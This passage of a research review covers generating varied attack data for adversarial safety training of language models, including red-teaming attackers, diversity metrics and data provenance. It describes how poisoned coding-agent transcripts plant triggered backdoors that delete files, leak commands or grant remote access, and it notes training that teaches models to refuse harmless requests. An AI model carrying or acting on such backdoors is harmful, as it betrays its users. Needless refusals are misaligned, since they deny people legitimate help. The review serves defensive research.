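Every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, but each rate comes from only 40 test cases. RETA's averages of 2.92% and 3.75% are seven and nine successes, each in 240 attempts. On Llama, MetaSecAlign allowed 12 successes, three more than RETA. RETA's worst result, 7.5%, is three successes in 40, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. However, the researchers chose cases in which the undefended agent was vulnerable, so these tests were probably harder than average.

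The Qwen agent with RETA also completed fewer of its users' tasks under these attacks than MetaSecAlign did (55.8% vs. 69.2%). It failed some tasks because it treated harmless information in a retrieved document as unsafe, even when the task required that information.

The novelty reward's contribution is hard to determine because the comparison has no version trained on attacks generated without it. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time against a version trained only on fixed templates, 17.5% against one trained on RETA's generated attacks, and 7.5% against the full method, so generated attacks made the biggest difference. Two other results for the version trained on generated attacks, 4.19% and 51.2%, are identical to those of a differently trained agent elsewhere in the paper, so there may be a copying error.

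*PIPETTE* keeps the dictionary and changes the defender's training to give feedback on individual tokens. It reports success rates of 0% to 10% for adaptive attacks on three models.

### Removing the reward for old attacks

In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues train an attacker against a victim model for a while, then fine-tune the victim to refuse the attacks found so far, so that old attacks stop working. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and start again. They do this for five rounds by default and pool the attacks from all of them. With a small Qwen model, the extra fine-tuning added 78 minutes to about 22 and a half hours of training.

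The method found attacks in six of the 11 hazard categories defined by the classifier that served as judge. The examples from each of three earlier methods fell into a single category. One of those methods explicitly rewarded differences between embeddings, but its attacks were still about much the same thing.

Yun and colleagues also tested each method's attacks on models trained against another method's prompts. Attacks from the best earlier method succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on Active Attacks' prompts, while Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the earlier method's. Active Attacks evidently covered most of the attacks the earlier method found, and many others.

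However, the example for one of the six categories, specialised advice, is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the classifier flagged anyway. An attacker that searches for new prompts that score well will also find the classifier's mistakes. If such questions go into the training data with refusals, the target model learns to refuse harmless requests. Yun and colleagues checked that their trained model still did well on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, but those tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

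The result fits Tava's finding that a learning defender slows the attacker's narrowing to a few attacks. The reset may matter just as much, since Tava's attacker kept its weights throughout and eventually narrowed. OpenAI's use of many defenders to train GPT-Red probably works in a similar way, because an attack that beats one defender may fail against another.

### Choosing in advance what to cover

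Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, list the variety they want before training starts. Their grid combines 14 kinds of harm with 11 attack styles, such as slang or role play, for a total of 154 cells. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and each one practises one cell at a time. The reward is

P(harmful answer) · P(right kind of harm) · P(right style)

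The reward multiplies the probabilities together, so an attack with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.36. An equally effective attack in the wrong style gets almost no reward, so the attacker can't score well by reusing one attack for every style. The method also stores successful attacks separately for each cell, so many successes in one cell don't displace the attacks in another.

Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% improvement in the number of cells filled compared with earlier methods. A cell counts as filled however weak its best attack is, so they also add up the harmfulness scores of the best attacks in all cells, and this total improved by 25.97%. The method's weakness is that a strategy nobody thought to list has no cell, whereas RETA's dictionary can add strategies during training. But a developer can easily see which cells in a grid are empty, and finding such gaps is much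 harder with 32 vectors.

### Penalising similarity

A penalty for similarity takes less preparation. Padmakumar and colleagues collected attacks their model wrote before training, then rewarded it during training for attacks whose embeddings were less similar to those of the earlier attacks. In one setting, the attacker became slightly less successful on familiar goals and more successful on unfamiliar ones, and its attacks were more varied than the original model's. In another setting, which had given the best results without the penalty, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. They had enough computing power for only one run of each, so they couldn't establish why.

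The penalty can also miss repetition because it compares each attack with a fixed set of old attacks, not with the attacker's other recent ones. Thousands of near-copies could all score well as long as they differed from the old set. RETA fixes this by regularly rebuilding its dictionary, which requires many more calls to a judge model.

### Working backwards from harmful answers

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a *diffusion language model* to write attacks instead of training an attacker. This kind of model can fill in any missing part of a text, so they gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that could have led to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best. During training, they also searched for changes to the internal representation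 of each prompt that would make the model being trained most likely to misbehave.

The tests used five kinds of attack on the trained models, and a model failed on a harmful request if any of the five succeeded. The Llama 3 model failed on 36% of requests, compared with 77% under the next-best defence. For a Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 18% and 75%.

Nearly all of that difference comes from one attack, which uses the same diffusion technique as the training data. On Llama, it succeeded 32% of the time against Hu and colleagues' model and 77% of the time against the next best, an older defence. None of the other four attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time against either model, and the older defence did slightly better on three of them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to resist the source of attacks it was trained on, but provides much less evidence that it can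 resist an unfamiliar one.

In a smaller experiment with Llama, training on 16 different prompts per behaviour instead of one cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. But when the researchers trained on the 16 *least* effective prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than after training on a single effective prompt. Variety helped only when the attacks worked, so a developer who asks any generator for unusual attacks still has to check that they succeed.

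Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how misleading generated attacks can be. The model's average loss on real attacks differs from its average loss on generated ones by at most

2 · M · ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated prompts are from real ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If a generator never produces strategies that make up 30% of real attacks, ε is at least 0.3. The bound then allows a gap of 60% of the largest possible loss, so a low loss on the generator's own attacks would guarantee very little.

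### Strategies that vanish between rounds

A strategy can also disappear by chance when developers train each new generator on the previous one's attacks. Suppose a strategy makes up 1% of a large set of attacks, and a developer takes a random sample of 200 to train the next generator. The sample contains two examples of the strategy on average, but the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

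Suppose also that each generator reproduces the strategies it has seen in the same proportions and invents none. If the new attacks replace the old ones, a strategy missing from one round can't return, so the risk of losing any given strategy builds up over successive rounds.

| Rounds of 200 attacks, each replacing the last | Chance that the strategy is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
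| 5 | 53% |

Filtering for success makes this worse if the rare strategy also succeeds less often. If it works 40% of the time and everything else works 60% of the time, its share of the successful attacks is 0.67%, and the chance of losing it in the first round doubles to 26%.

Chance alone eliminates common strategies slowly. Let D be the probability that two randomly chosen attacks use different strategies. Each round of resampling n attacks multiplies the expected value of D by 1 − 1/n, so with 200 attacks, it takes about 138 rounds to halve. In the earlier example, where the attacker learned only from its successes, D fell from 50% to about 3% in ten rounds. Small samples mainly put rare strategies at risk of being lost, while a success-only reward also eliminates common ones that work slightly less well than the best.

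Shumailov and colleagues made this kind of loss widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on ordinary text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Rare content tended to disappear first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text, an effect the researchers called *model collapse*. The causes they identified included sampling and the errors each model makes in learning from its data. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites this loss of rare cases as a reason to track the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

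Real generators can preserve rare attacks better or worse than the one in the example. A language model's original training data describes many attacks, so the model may reinvent one that is missing from its latest dataset. But models also tend to overproduce whatever is most common, so a rare attack's share of the data can shrink faster than random sampling would predict.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

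In Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment, each model's output replaced the previous round's training data. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers usually add generated data to the data they already have. In their experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules, the models got worse each round when generated data replaced the earlier data, but adding it to the earlier data largely stopped the decline.

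They also proved this for linear regression, a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, round i trains on i times as much data as the first round, and the new noise matters less and less. The error is then at most

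1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the error after the first round. After ten rounds, that sum is 1.55, compared with 10 for replacement, and it never exceeds 1.65 however many rounds follow.

Others doubt that adding data solves the problem. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of generated data, such as 1%, can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier result because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether the model does as well as it would with only real data. A developer could keep the error from growing and still end up with a worse model than real data alone would produce.

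Keeping old attacks in the dataset preserves the rare ones, but they can still become too rare to matter as new attacks are added. Suppose the first 200 attacks include two that use a rare strategy, and nine further rounds add 1,800 attacks that don't. The strategy's share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the developer then trains on a random 200 of the 2,000 attacks, there is about an 81% chance that none of them use the strategy. Keeping the old data therefore protects the strategy only if the developer trains on the whole dataset or deliberately includes examples of each strategy.

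Accumulating attacks also can't add strategies that nobody found. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with real data that covered what they wanted to model. A narrow generator's attacks lack that coverage from the start, so keeping all of them still leaves a narrow set.

The better remedies for narrow attackers keep old data. He et al. save successful attacks throughout the attacker's training and always keep the strategies from the original templates in their dictionary. Yun et al. pool the attacks from all rounds because a model fine-tuned on each round in turn might favour the latest attacks. Attacks from early in training are often the most varied, so a developer who samples only from the finished attacker may get the least varied set.

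Filtering can have the same effect as replacing the data. A pipeline like Google's for Gemini keeps an attack only if it works on the current model. Once that model resists a strategy, new attacks of that kind fail the filter and are left out of the next training set. If the developer trains the next model from an earlier starting point, or if the model gradually loses its resistance during other training, the old strategy may work again. A developer can guard against this by keeping some examples of every strategy that has worked, including those the current model resists.

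## Whether prompting for diversity covers the distribution

Prompting a repetitive generator for variety usually makes its examples less alike, but they may still leave out attacks that real people will try. Developers can't detect these omissions with most published measures of diversity.

### Diversity, coverage and density

*Diversity* means that the examples in a set differ from one another. *Support coverage* is how much of the range of possible cases the set includes, however rare each case is. *Density match* is how closely the frequency of each case in the set matches its real frequency.

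Suppose real attackers use five strategies, which make up 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of their attacks. Three developers each generate 100 examples.

| Set | Pairs with different wording | Strategies covered | Examples to replace to match real frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded: 100 different wordings of the commonest strategy | 100% | 1 of 5 | 40 |
| Balanced: 20 near-copies of one attack for each strategy | 81% | 5 of 5 | 45 |
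| Proportional: 61, 25, 10, 4 and 0 near-copies of one attack per strategy | 56% | 4 of 5 | 1 |

Each set comes first in one column. Only the balanced set covers every strategy, but it has the worst density match, worse even than the set with a single strategy.

Coverage usually matters most when training a model to resist attacks, because an attacker can pick a strategy that the developer left out. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for coverage in stress tests of AI products, on the grounds that rare users cause many of the critical failures and hardly appear in a set that matches real frequencies. A developer with full coverage can also resample the set to match any frequencies, but resampling cannot add missing cases. Density still matters for an attack detector, because its false alarms depend on how common each feature is in attacks and in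 harmless requests.

### What the usual measures miss

A common measure of diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of examples, so identical texts score 0. But embeddings respond strongly to subject matter, so examples that apply one strategy to invoices, holiday bookings and medical records can score well. Maximising the average distance can also produce a sparse population with large holes in it, as Paglieri and colleagues point out.

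*Self-BLEU* measures how many of the short word sequences in each example also occur in the others, so a low score means less repetition. It doesn't measure what an example is trying to do. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sets of harmful requests, three of which, including its own, had the same Self-BLEU of 0.04. When a language model sorted the requests into 100 kinds of malicious intent, TRIDENT's set was spread much more evenly than the other two. Its entropy corresponds to about 74 equally common kinds, compared with about 46 and 47 for the others.

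The *Vendi score* estimates how many really different examples a set contains. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of the n examples, from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to 1, and the score is

exp(−Σ λ · log λ)

A set of 100 identical examples scores 1, and a set of 100 unrelated examples scores 100. The score depends on what K counts as similar. If K compares wording, the reworded set above scores 100, the balanced set 5 and the proportional set 2.7. If K compares strategies, the reworded set scores 1 and the other two scores stay the same. Rare cases add little to the score. A set with 90 copies of one attack and 10 of another scores 1.4, while an even split would score 2.

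*SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging generated tests of AI agents, bases K on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. Tool calls reflect what an attack does more closely than its wording does. But *SynAE* acknowledges that without domain knowledge, it is unclear whether a set of tests covers the range of cases.

A developer can compute all three measures without any real attacks because they only compare the generated examples with each other. This is convenient, but a strategy that appears in none of the examples has no effect on the score. *Less is Enough* (2026) adds that measures based on wording or general-purpose embeddings miss the features that improve a trained model. Its method finds features inside a language model and generates examples of the ones that a dataset lacks.

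Measuring how well generated data covers the real world requires real examples for comparison. For generated images, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) measures coverage as the share of real images that have at least one generated image close by. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), researchers rarely report such measures, although generated data often contains too few examples of uncommon cases.

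### Drawing more samples

Suppose a generator knows 20 strategies but uses two of them for 98% of its output, as an attacker trained only on success might. The other 18 share the remaining 2% equally, so each has a probability of about 0.11%. The expected number of strategies missing from n samples is

18 · (1 − 0.02/18)ⁿ

With 1,000 samples, about six strategies are missing. With 5,000, the expected number of missing strategies is below 0.1, so in this case a larger sample would solve the problem of missing strategies. The developer would still need to rebalance the data, because two strategies would have about 4,900 examples between them and each of the others would have five or six.

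Many rare strategies will be much rarer than that. If the generator writes one of them once in a million attempts, 5,000 samples have a 0.5% chance of including it. If the generator always refuses to write a strategy, or lacks the knowledge to, that strategy will be missing from a sample of any size.

Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, does not reliably produce useful rare cases. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models and found that a few tokens have most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes sensible and nonsensical tokens. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to nonsensical tokens. Cutting off the tail removes those tokens along with many sensible ones.

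The losses multiply over the length of a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the valid texts remain possible. Larger models were only slightly better. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 kept answering Valparaíso.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues followed the tail for at most three tokens and used a judge model to decide which continuations were valid, so their measurements are approximate. The measurements also concern ways of sampling from a single prompt, and a different prompt changes the probabilities themselves.

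### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* asks the model for, say, five answers and a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the repetition to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same rating for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. Training on such ratings changes the probability p of each equally good answer to something proportional to

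p^γ, with γ greater than 1

With a γ of 5, a model that originally split its answers 60% to 40% would split them about 88% to 12%. Asking for a set of answers with probabilities is supposed to restore the original split.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting, measured by embeddings. Human raters also found the texts more varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave jokes written one at a time 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93 and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the plain list scored 2.76, barely above the 2.74 for stories written one at a time, while the list with probabilities scored 3.06.

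The researchers tested coverage and density match separately, using 40 questions with many known answers, such as naming a US state. Verbalized sampling improved both. But the reference frequencies came from a large collection of training text, so a good match means the model names each state about as often as people write about it. For attacks, the equivalent reference would be how often people write about each strategy, which may be very different from how often they use it.

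The value of prompting for diversity is easier to judge for training data. The researchers had models write 1,000 maths questions using different prompting methods, then trained smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Training on the repetitive questions that models wrote one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions written as a plain list raised it to 34.3% and those from basic verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

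*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from verbalized sampling over simply asking for every answer. The known answers to simple questions were easy to list, and GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when simply asked for all of them, but 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model rose from 92.4% to 93.8% with verbalized sampling. Neither model covered every known answer, even with up to 1,000 answers.

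### Generated people compared with real ones

The best available test of coverage concerns personas, which are descriptions of invented people that developers use to vary generated text. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a program that could produce a varied population for any setting, such as customers of a food delivery service.

The researchers first had a model write 50 questionnaires. Each one describes a setting and usually has two or three *axes*, such as how threatening people find a new technology and how much opportunity they see in it. The program chooses where each persona should fall on the axes, then writes a full description of the persona from those positions. A language model answers the questions in character, and the average answers on each axis are the persona's coordinates.

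AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, then improved the program over 500 rounds. The search used six measures because a program can easily score well on any one of them with a poor set of personas. For example, a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume but leave its interior empty. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a 27-billion-parameter model, but the finished program takes little compute to run.

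This showed only that the personas filled a space the researchers had defined. The researchers then compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire they hadn't used in the search.

| Source of personas | Human range covered | Personas within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 98% |
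| Diversity prompt | 54.1% | 100% |
| Personas based on US population statistics | 51.5% | 100% |
| Invented life stories | 44.0% | 100% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 100% |

The diversity prompt was a strong baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten the same starting program with the same goal, but in a single pass. The evolved program leads by 8.8 points in the table, but the size of that lead is quite uncertain. Across 500 random resamples of 80 personas, it averaged 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.0.

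Other real people, scored in the same way, covered 91.1% of the human range. The diversity prompt fell 37 percentage points short of that, and three days of automated search closed about a quarter of the gap. The program's density match was also the best of the five, although nobody had optimised it for human data. The worst method had a perfect score in the last column because it produced only average personas, which are realistic.

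Nobody could have found the remaining gap without the human answers, because the personas looked varied by every internal measure and judge models rated at least 93% of them realistic. A fixed set of axes was just as necessary. Paglieri and colleagues write that the true range of human attitudes is unknown, so they measure coverage only within the space those axes define. If they had chosen the axes after seeing the personas, they could have picked ones on which the personas happened to vary. The measure misses both differences and gaps in anything the questionnaire doesn't cover.

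Attacks have no standard set of dimensions like the Big Five personality traits. An answer on a five-point scale always falls between one and five, but a new attack strategy may not fit any existing axis.

Another experiment by Paglieri and colleagues is closer to adversarial testing. Groups of 25 personas reacted to two invented products, and a model collected their complaints. On an assistant for people moving to London, personas from the evolved program found 78.9% of the known problems, and those from the diversity prompt found 73.7%. On a food delivery plan, the figures were 76.9% and 73.8%, a gap within the margin of error. The list of known problems was pooled from what all the methods found, so it omits any problem that every method missed, and the true coverage could be much lower.

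### What a persona should specify

Adding detail to a persona doesn't seem to make a model's answers much more diverse. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared detailed personas with shortened ones, such as "a PR manager" without the manager's specialities. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts in character. The researchers measured how much the answers could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more.

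Llama 3.3's compression ratio was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either a short or a detailed one. DeepSeek-V3's was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. Telling Llama to keep its answers short lowered its ratio to 2.57, more than any persona did. Kambhatla and colleagues found that two published sets of instructions written from personas were more repetitive than two sets written by people. These are mostly measures of wording, and the researchers leave diversity of meaning as an open question.

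Lee and colleagues, who had models write abusive comments for online discussions, got more favourable results. With personas, Llama 3.1 70B's Self-BLEU fell from 3.9 to 1.7 on their scale, its vocabulary grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words, and it spread its comments more evenly over the types of harm. Four existing detectors caught 13.5% of the generated comments on average, compared with 24% and 29% for two sets of real trolling comments.

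A difference in method can reconcile the two studies. Lee and colleagues' personas combine a user profile with a strategy drawn at random from a list of six kinds of trolling, which guarantees some variety in the types of harm, whereas Kambhatla and colleagues varied only who was speaking. For generating attacks, specifying what the attacker does is probably more useful than adding personal details such as a hometown or a hobby. But the generator then depends on the list, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list may miss new strategies.

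Their claim that their data is comparable in diversity to human-curated data also depends on how diversity is measured. Their set is the most diverse of nine when measured by the area its comments cover on a two-dimensional map of embeddings, but third when measured by the average distance between comments. A few unusual comments can enlarge the area considerably, and flattening embeddings to two dimensions distorts distances.

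Wu and colleagues' TRIDENT uses personas to make training data. A Llama model without safety training generates scenarios for 14 kinds of harm, then characters for each scenario, then other characters connected to those, and finally requests in each character's voice. One version of the dataset also disguises the requests with six published attack methods. GPT-4o mini writes the safe replies.

The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples each from this version and six earlier datasets. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time after training on TRIDENT and 10.4% after training on the next-best dataset. TRIDENT beat every earlier dataset on only three of the tests, all of which included attacks made with its own methods. The better average is therefore good evidence that covering more attack methods helps against those methods, but only weak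 evidence that it helps against others.

Developers can also have a model draw up the list. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, the Google tool mentioned earlier for expanding known injections. A model divides the subject into factors and each factor into a tree of increasingly narrow categories, and the tool samples from the branches. Coverage is the share of categories at each level that have at least one example. This is much easier to inspect than an embedding score, but if the model omits a branch, the data will lack it and the coverage figure won't show the gap. To reduce that risk, Simula prompts the model for each set of subcategories several times and uses a critic to look for omissions.

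### Attacks modelled on human ones

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) shows why the source of the variety matters. Its experiment used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In three successive rounds, people had written examples that fooled the best model available at the time. The researchers trained a classifier on the first round's examples plus different kinds of generated attacks, then measured its accuracy on all three rounds.

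| Generated attacks added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations steered towards the right label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Only the imitations of human attacks raised accuracy substantially on the later rounds. Word substitutions lowered it on round 2 and raised it by one or two points on round 3. Imitating ordinary examples instead of attacks raised it by at most about four points. In a second task, detecting hate speech, the steered imitations helped only slightly on later rounds and the plain ones didn't help at all.

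The plain imitations were far more useful for training than TextFooler's attacks, although TextFooler's did better on the usual measures of a good attack. TextFooler's attacks fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for the imitations, and had the right label more often (51% compared with 39%). By a standard measure, they were also more similar to the human attacks of round 2. Similarity to real attacks can therefore mislead when used alone to judge a dataset, and the surest test is to train a model on the data.

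Imitation needs a reasonable supply of human attacks. With 1,024, generated data still improved accuracy on both later rounds. With 500, it improved accuracy on round 3 but reduced it on round 2, and with 100 or 200 it had no real benefit. The models were small by current standards, and the same kind of crowd-sourcing produced all three rounds. The people who wrote the later rounds never saw the improved classifier, so they couldn't adapt to it.

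Google starts from a catalogue of attacks found by testers and outside researchers, which is consistent with these results. A generator that expands such a catalogue at least begins with attacks that people have actually carried out.

### Tests a developer could run

The most informative test uses attacks written by people who had no part in making the training data. The developer withholds these attacks from the generator, including from its prompts and examples, and trains one model with the generated data and one without it. The difference in attack success between the two models shows what the data contributed. A new group of people should then attack the model trained with the generated data, since real attackers will adapt to it.

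The held-out set has to be large enough to include uncommon strategies. If a strategy makes up 2% of human attacks, a random sample of 150 attacks has a 95% chance of containing it at least once. Estimating the strategy's success rate would take many more attacks.

Reviewers can use the same human attacks to measure coverage by labeling the strategy of each one and checking whether the generated set contains that strategy. Scoring a second group of human attacks in the same way provides a realistic ceiling, like the 91.1% for personas. The ceiling is needed to interpret the result, because coverage of 60% looks poor if the ceiling is 91% but quite good if it is 65%.

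A quicker way to decide whether to keep sampling is to label the strategies in the generated set and count those that appear exactly once. The standard Good–Turing estimate divides that count by the number of samples to approximate the probability that the next sample will use an unseen strategy. In the example with 20 strategies, 1,000 samples would contain about 6.6 strategies that appear once, on average, which gives a probability of 0.66% and matches the true figure. But the estimate describes only what the generator would write next, so it would soon reach zero for a generator that can produce only two strategies, even if many others exist.

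A developer can measure how much a gap in the data matters by withholding a known strategy from training and then attacking the model with it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on a benchmark disguised with one attack method, attacks succeeded 44% of the time before training. After training on a single different method, they succeeded 49% or 36% of the time, depending on the method. After training on a mixture that included the benchmark's own method, they succeeded 9% of the time. Training on a single method protected better against two other collections of attacks, cutting success from 49% to 26–30% on one and from 45% to 24–28% on the other.

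Withholding some kinds of harm from the training data had a similar effect. A model trained on only two of the 14 kinds did somewhat better on those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse on the other 12.

The developer should repeat this test for each strategy, because some pairs of strategies are much more alike than others. When removing a strategy, the developer also has to remove near-copies under other labels, which may have remained for the two attack families that He and colleagues counted as held out. The developer can also withhold the strategy from the generator's instructions and examples to see whether the generator produces it anyway. If it doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the generator probably produces it less than 0.3% of the time, and the developer will have to add it by hand.

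## Tracing where generated data came from

The *provenance* of a piece of data, the record of which model, prompts, sources and edits produced it, may help to find a fault that nobody can see in the data itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on 12 November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands, which is a good reason to keep such records.

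### The attack on coding agents

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, tested this kind of attack on coding agents. These agents read files, run commands and read the results, often with the same permissions as their users. The researchers had a large Qwen3.5 model solve about 2,400 programming tasks and kept the full transcripts. They then edited copies of some transcripts so that the agent encountered a trigger in something it read and responded with a harmful command. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's files, leaked every command the user ran, or gave an attacker remote access. The researchers paired each poisoned transcript with a clean copy and fine-tuned two small Qwen3.5 models on the whole mixture.

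| Poisoned transcripts | Share of the mixture | Attack success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 240 | Up to 8% | 0% |
| About 600 | 17% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 25% | 84–95% |

The first row comes from tests with only one of the three commands. The backdoor rarely activated without its trigger. In another version, it worked only when the agent's software offered one particular tool, so a test using software without that tool would have missed it.

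The poisoning made both models worse at programming. Syros and colleagues report that a short round of reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact and recovered most or all of the loss, which would give people a reason to download the poisoned model. This fits the smaller model, whose score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of work in a terminal, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%. But the clean model never had the extra training, so the comparison makes the poisoned model look better than it should. The larger model did not recover on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. Its score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after the extra training.

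The researchers did all of this in sandboxes, released none of the poisoned models and used none of them on real users, so the results show only what an attacker could do. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published two days before *Trained to betray*, described a different attack, which plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft hasn't seen that technique in real use.

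### Which records would have exposed it

The large Qwen model that wrote the transcripts was sound, and the poison came from later edits, so a record of the generator alone would not have revealed it. A developer who had the generator's original output could have compared it with the final dataset and found that a quarter of the transcripts had changed. Reading the dataset would also have exposed the poison, because the agent's reasoning in the poisoned transcripts openly acknowledges the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left these acknowledgements out, attack success in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

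Tracing the data is much harder for someone who downloads the finished checkpoint, because the attacker may be the only person with the training records. An attacker can publish a record that leaves out any edits they made, so a published record is useful only if someone else can check it, for example by retraining the model from the listed data.

Records can also start too late to capture poisoning. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text and then used only clean data to turn it into an agent. The 4-billion-parameter version still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. A full record of its later training would have contained nothing suspicious. Editing a model's neurons leaves no trace in a data record, although comparing the weights with the originals would reveal the change.

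### A record for one example

Two recent tools for generating training data keep much of what an investigator would need. *CuratorKIT* (2026) attaches a provenance record to each generated example. If it can't parse a model's response, it saves the raw response and the reason for rejecting it. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) recommends keeping seed identifiers, prompts, model names, validation scores and discarded examples during development.

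The next table shows an invented record for one safe reply to an email that contains an injection.

| Field | Entry | Faults it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and version | Model A, release of 3 June, with a hash of its weights | Poison in one release, or attacks that a newer release refuses to write |
| Base model | The same one the target model started from | Hidden traits, which pass most easily between models with a shared base |
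| System prompt | Version 3, which warns against obeying retrieved text | Side effects of the warning, such as needless refusals |
| Seed data | Attack 212 from a public collection, ordinary email 9,040 | Planted triggers, or thousands of rewordings of one attack |
| Filters | Passed both; four rejected drafts kept, with reasons | Kinds of example that the filters remove |
| Judge | Model B, from the same company as Model A | Preferences that the judge and generator share |
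| Later edits | Model C shortened the reply on 9 June; hashes from before and after | Poison that somebody added after generation |

Suppose the finished model refuses too many harmless requests about travel. The developer checks the travel examples and finds refusals in 62 of the 200 written under version 3 of the system prompt, but in only 8 of the 200 written under version 2. The warning added in version 3 is the most likely cause. But if the developer had also switched to a new generator that day, they couldn't tell from the record which change was responsible. And if one biased generator wrote every example, as in most of the phantom transfer experiments, the developer has no second group to compare.

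The model version matters because a company can change the model behind a name. When Becker and colleagues repeated an old procedure, GPT-4 wrote no hateful texts, and a reader couldn't tell why from a record containing only the name "GPT-4".

The seed field is useful even before anything goes wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, planted faulty examples in generated data and found that having the exact source behind each example helped stronger judge models spot unfaithful text. Seed records also let a developer keep all variants of one attack together when splitting data into training and test sets. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) preserves such splits in a set of synthetic speech. It separates the history of how a model generated an example from the history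 of how that example affected another model, and treats the first as a prerequisite for studying the second.

Recording which model judged the data can reveal that a separate judge is less independent than it seems. *CuratorKIT* supports a separate judge so that a model doesn't score its own work leniently, but its sample settings use GPT-4o mini as the generator and GPT-4o as the judge. This pairing may leave some of the favouritism that Li, Sun and colleagues measured.

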